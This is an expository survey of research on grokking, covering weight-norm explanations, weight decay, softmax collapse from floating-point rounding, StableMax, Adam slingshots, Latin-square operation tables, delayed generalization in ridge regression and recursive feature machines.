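Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained grokking by the size of a network's weights. They fixed the weight norm, trained the network to the lowest training loss it could reach at that norm, and repeated this for many norms. Training loss plotted against the norm was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero from a certain norm upward. Test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near some norm w꜀.

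Suppose a network starts with a norm w₀ well above w꜀. It first moves to nearby weights that fit the training data. The loss gradient there is almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the network. If decay of strength γ shrinks the norm as w₀ · exp(−γt), the network reaches w꜀ at time

t = ln(w₀/w꜀) / γ.

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the time the network takes to generalize. To check this, the researchers trained a small network to imitate another one, starting from weights twice the usual size. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to the decay, while the time to fit the training set did not depend on it. With starting weights half the usual size, the network generalized quickly even without decay.

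Networks grok modular addition from ordinary starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue that this happens because a network needs larger weights to work with random codes for the numbers than with orderly ones. The weight norm rises during memorization and later falls below its starting value. When they kept the norm small throughout training, the delay before generalization almost disappeared.

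Manir and Rupa found that five set-ups of equal width, with different architectures, activations and optimizers, all grokked at a similar weight size (a root-mean-square weight of 0.0219 ± 0.0032). The GELU network reached that size 6.9 times as fast as the ReLU network. This fits the argument, but 0.0219 may simply be the weight size of the solution that all these networks learn. *Omnigrok* also reports an exception to the role of weight decay, a network that predicted a property of molecules and grokked without any decay when its starting weights were three times the usual size.

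### Norm minimization among perfect fits

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the norm argument with a model that learns to add from one example. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. From starting weights of −1 and 1, it quickly reaches about 0 and 2. These weights fit the example but give 3 + 5 = 10. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit equally well, and weight decay slowly moves the model along this line to the pair with the smallest norm. That pair is 1 and 1, which adds any two numbers correctly. (With decay of strength λ, both weights actually end at 2/(2 + λ), so weaker decay gives a more accurate result but takes longer.)

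In a neural network, the perfect fits form a curved surface instead of a line. Musat proved that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to this surface as the network approaches it. The loss then keeps the network close to the surface, while weight decay moves it along the surface in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. The proof assumes squared loss, a smooth network, very small training steps and very weak decay.

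*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* contains a similar proof for general smooth losses. In the limit of weak decay, the network first trains as if there were no decay, and at times of order 1/λ it begins to drift toward smaller norm. The theorem covers only the path of the weights, so it doesn't imply that test loss falls. That would also require perfect fits with smaller norms to generalize better.

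Musat simulated grokking without a memorization phase, using a two-layer network and addition mod 37. At every step, Musat set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, so training loss was zero from the start, and changed the first layer only to lower the total norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the embedding formed circles. In this network, lowering the norm while fitting the training data exactly was enough to produce both the delay and the Fourier features.

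### Grokking without weight decay

Minimizing the weight norm through weight decay is only one way to get a network to generalize. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a two-layer network without biases that grokked many modular operations with no explicit regularization. Regularization and adaptive optimizers such as Adam made it grok sooner and from less data. Gromov also derived a formula for weights that give perfect accuracy on any operation of the form f₁(a) + f₂(b) mod p. Training found approximately these weights with or without regularization.

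Mehendale and Chopra trained similar plain networks with squared loss and found that they grokked about as soon without weight decay as with it. In their standard runs, with a weight decay of 0.01, the weight norm kept growing late in training, so these networks do not follow the path in Musat's proof.

This result seems to contradict *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, which states that, as far as its authors know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The two may be compatible, because the loss gradient could still drive learning in Mehendale and Chopra's standard runs while test accuracy was low. Under squared loss, training stops only when the outputs match their targets exactly. Training accuracy in these runs was 97.8% at step 8,000, when test accuracy was below 5%, and it reached 100% only as the networks generalized. The delay before generalization was also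 shorter than in most grokking experiments.

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) found that grokking with cross-entropy loss and no regularization happened almost only at the onset of slingshots. These are recurring episodes late in a run when training with Adam becomes unstable. The weights of the last layer grow, the loss spikes, and training settles down again. Later work traced the spikes to rounding errors, though Thilak and Littwin had interpreted the effect as a useful bias of adaptive optimizers.

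### How rounding can stop learning

Cross-entropy uses the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The gradient on the correct answer's logit is its probability minus 1, and the gradient on a wrong answer's logit is that answer's probability. In exact arithmetic, these gradients add up to zero.

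Suppose there are three answers, and the correct one has a logit of 20 and the others 0. Training then goes wrong in the following steps:

1. The software subtracts the largest logit from all three, so the sum is 1 + e⁻²⁰ + e⁻²⁰, or about 1.0000000041.
2. Just above 1, the numbers that a computer can store in 32 bits are about 0.00000012 apart, so it rounds the sum to exactly 1.
3. The correct answer's probability becomes 1 and the loss becomes 0. The gradient on the correct logit also becomes 0, when it should be −0.0000000041.
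4. The two wrong logits keep their gradients of about 0.0000000021 each, because 32-bit numbers are much finer near zero. The gradients no longer add up to zero.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this error softmax collapse and argued that it is why many networks fail to grok without regularization. A network that already fits its training data can keep lowering cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, increasing every weight by 10% increases the logits by 21% and leaves every prediction unchanged. Once the networks fit their training data, the updates to their output layers pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits (cosine similarity up to 0.9). According to Prieto and colleagues, this scaling first delays generalization and then leads to softmax collapse, which stops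 learning.

They tested the idea on addition mod 113 without weight decay. With enough training pairs, networks began to generalize, then stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came later when the softmax used 64-bit numbers. With 40% of the pairs, it came before test accuracy had risen. The researchers then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly (x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x). With this change, which they call StableMax, the networks grokked on the same data without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially.

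Their other method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ.

Networks trained with this method generalized almost as soon as they fitted the training set, and sooner than networks trained with the best weight decay setting the researchers found. They conclude that scaling the logits causes the delay. But a small step perpendicular to the weights also leaves their norm almost unchanged, so the weight-norm argument predicts a similar result.

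#### Correcting the arithmetic alone

StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, isolated the effect of rounding by rewriting the standard formula so that it never adds a tiny number to 1 before computing the gradient. They trained two-layer networks on a² + b² mod 97 without weight decay. With the standard formula, test accuracy rose to 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margins reached the rounding limit near step 1,250. With the corrected formula, it kept rising to 85%. These networks could learn most of the task without weight decay once the arithmetic was accurate.

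Rounding is not the basic cause of the delay, though. Transformers with the corrected formula still grokked on addition mod 31 with a weight decay of 1, but they did so sooner and more reliably. Their average test accuracy was 100%, compared with 94% under the standard formula.

The corrected formula also eliminated slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grokking or Glitching?* that using 64-bit numbers only in the loss calculation did too. These spikes arise because Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. During collapse, the gradients almost vanish, and so does this average. When the margin of some example falls back below the rounding limit, its gradient suddenly returns, and Adam divides it by a very small number. In their experiments, the resulting update was typically about 50 times as large as the previous epoch's.

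On modular division, Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy jump at each spike, which supports Thilak and Littwin's observation. But Barron and colleagues argue the benefit depends on the network. If the network has a normalization layer before the output and no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, which acts like lowering the learning rate. Without normalization or weight decay, a spike can destroy what the network has learned, as it did on a² + b².

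Weight decay does not always prevent this rounding problem. Adam adds a small constant ε to its divisor, and Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay the margins, measured against all the wrong answers together rather than just the highest one, stop growing near ln(1/ε). For the default ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, just above the 32-bit rounding limit of 16.6. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues avoided the problem by using 64-bit numbers, whose limit is 36.7. In 32-bit experiments with default settings, rounding may cause part of the delay or of the variation between runs.

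### How the loss function changes the answer

Squared loss gives every output a definite target, so a network that keeps scaling up its outputs eventually overshoots those targets and the loss rises. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why shallow networks can grok without weight decay under squared loss. Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

Cross-entropy loss cannot reach zero at any finite weight norm, so without weight decay, the weights of a network that fits its data grow without limit. The theorem in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* excludes such cases for this reason. Such a network may still generalize in principle, but extremely slowly. Liu, Cao and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that unregularized grokking under cross-entropy would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps of plain gradient descent. Adam can be much faster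 because it scales up tiny gradients.

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general. When it is used, it favors lower-norm solutions among those that fit the data, and it also restrains the growth of the logits, which helps to prevent collapse. Removing it from a cross-entropy experiment removes both effects, so a failure to grok does not show which one mattered.

The delay also depends on how the network receives the numbers. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together without regularization. They attribute this to the shorter codes, which make the examples harder to memorize.

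### Operation tables without a group

Fourier features do not depend on weight decay either. In Prieto and colleagues' StableMax networks, a few frequencies dominated the output weights even without weight decay to remove the others. The researchers call this evidence superficial, but it suggests the cleanup Nanda and colleagues described is not essential to a sparse Fourier solution.

It is harder to tell whether grokking requires a task with Fourier structure. Gu and colleagues studied Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The table of any group is a Latin square, but most large Latin squares are not group tables.

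The scrambled addition tables all grokked, although they show no waves when their symbols are listed in written order. Expressed as polynomials, they have about as many terms as irregular tables. But the network receives arbitrary symbols, so scrambling them only reorders the rows of its embedding and output weights. Networks can therefore learn the same Fourier algorithm as for ordinary addition, with waves that become visible when the symbols are put back in their original order.

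Gu and colleagues proved that this structure is enough for commutative groups, in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. Among the networks of smallest norm that fit the training examples with a margin of at least 1, even the worst approaches perfect test accuracy as the number of symbols grows, whatever fixed share of the table is in the training set. The proof constructs a low-norm network that uses Fourier multiplication, with the number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the number of symbols. It then shows that, for nearly every choice of training examples, no network of similarly small norm can fit them and still be wrong on a constant share of the table. The theorem does not establish that training reaches such a network, or how long that would take.

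For random Latin squares, they proved that no learning method can succeed as the table grows. There are so many Latin squares that the training entries leave most of the other entries undetermined. With 97 symbols and 30% of the table used for training, their bound makes a test accuracy above about 84% extremely unlikely. When networks fail on irregular tables, as Gu and colleagues' did, the missing entries are unpredictable, so the failure is not evidence that networks need a group.

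Tables with partial structure are more informative. With 64 symbols and 30% of each table for training, six runs per table gave these results:

| Table | Type | Median test accuracy | Runs at 99% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of six-digit binary numbers | commutative group | 100% | 6 |
| Addition mod 64 | commutative group | 94.9% | 3 |
| Two separate additions mod 8 | commutative group | 94.1% | 2 |
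| Rotations and reflections of a 32-sided polygon | non-commutative group | 87.0% | 1 |
| Addition mod 8 paired with a random 8-symbol table | not built as a group | 23.1% | 1 |

In the last row, each symbol has two parts, one that follows addition and one that follows an irregular table. One run still reached 99% accuracy. Results were better when Gu and colleagues paired a random 8-symbol table with XOR on three binary digits. Median accuracy was 1.7% when networks trained on 20% of the table, 88.2% with 30%, and 98.5% with 40%. Networks can therefore generalize even when the table as a whole does not come from a group.

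This is possible because the irregular part is small and repeats. A random 8-symbol table has 64 entries, and each applies to 64 of the 4,096 cells in the full table. With 30% of the cells used for training, each entry appears about 19 times. The network can memorize the irregular part and still generalize if it learns that the symbols have two parts. A random 32-symbol table paired with a single binary digit doesn't repeat enough, since each entry applies to only four cells. Networks trained on that task got the binary digit right more than 98% of the time, but their accuracy on the full answer was no better than chance.

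Group symmetry explains the regular part of such a table, but not how the network separates the two parts or handles the irregular one. Grokking more broadly seems to depend on the task having some regularity that appears repeatedly in the training examples. The group structure of modular addition is an especially strong example of such regularity.

### A delay in linear regression

Xu and colleagues studied grokking in ridge regression, without a neural network. Their model has m fixed features and learns one weight for each by gradient descent with weight decay, using n training examples, where n is smaller than m.

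The examples constrain at most n directions in weight space, and training removes the error along these directions relatively quickly. The loss has no gradient in the other directions, so the random starting weights remain there until weight decay removes them. In Musat's example, the training data constrain w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂.

Each step multiplies the unconstrained part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Reducing it by a factor R therefore takes about

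ln R / (ηλ)

steps. For small λ, the time to fit the training set depends on η and on the features but hardly on λ. Weaker decay therefore lengthens only the wait for generalization, while a lower learning rate slows both stages. Larger starting weights lengthen the wait only logarithmically. In their standard experiment, with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the unconstrained part halves about every 6,900 steps. The measured times followed the predicted dependence on λ and on the size of the starting weights.

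However, that experiment sets a low bar for generalization. The researchers counted the model as generalizing when its squared test error fell to 0.01. With their 1,000 features and a target whose weights had norm 1, a model that always answered zero would have an error of only 0.001. The late improvement therefore shows that the random starting weights had faded, but it does not show that the model had learned much about the target. The theorem is stronger because it guarantees any chosen error given enough examples, and the number it requires grows as the inverse square of that error.

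Their tests on two-layer ReLU networks used a target that was always zero, so these tests also mainly measured how fast the starting function disappeared. The proof still shows that a long delay scaling with 1/(ηλ) is not by itself evidence that a network has learned new features. Pracher and colleagues accept that this applies to their own kernel scaling law, and cite further work on late generalization in Gaussian processes and logistic models.

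### A kernel machine that learns modular arithmetic

Kernel methods can also grok modular arithmetic if their features can change. Mallinar and colleagues showed this with recursive feature machines in a 2024 study that both Xu and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues cite. A recursive feature machine alternates between fitting a kernel predictor to the training data and adjusting the kernel to emphasize the input directions that most affect the predictions. It has no layers of neurons and doesn't learn its features by gradient descent on weights. According to Prieto and colleagues, the training and test losses did not show in advance that the machine would generalize.

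This doesn't conflict with Mohamadi and colleagues' limit on kernel methods, which applies only to kernels fixed before training. In most grokking experiments, late generalization, feature learning and a neural network occur together. This result and the regression proof show that late generalization can occur without feature learning, and that feature learning can occur without a neural network.

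Fourier features follow from the addition table itself, as Wang and colleagues showed, so both kernel machines and neural networks can learn them. Finding these features in a model therefore shows that the model reflects the symmetry of addition, but not that it contains a particular neural circuit. Nanda and colleagues' removal experiments are stronger evidence for a circuit.
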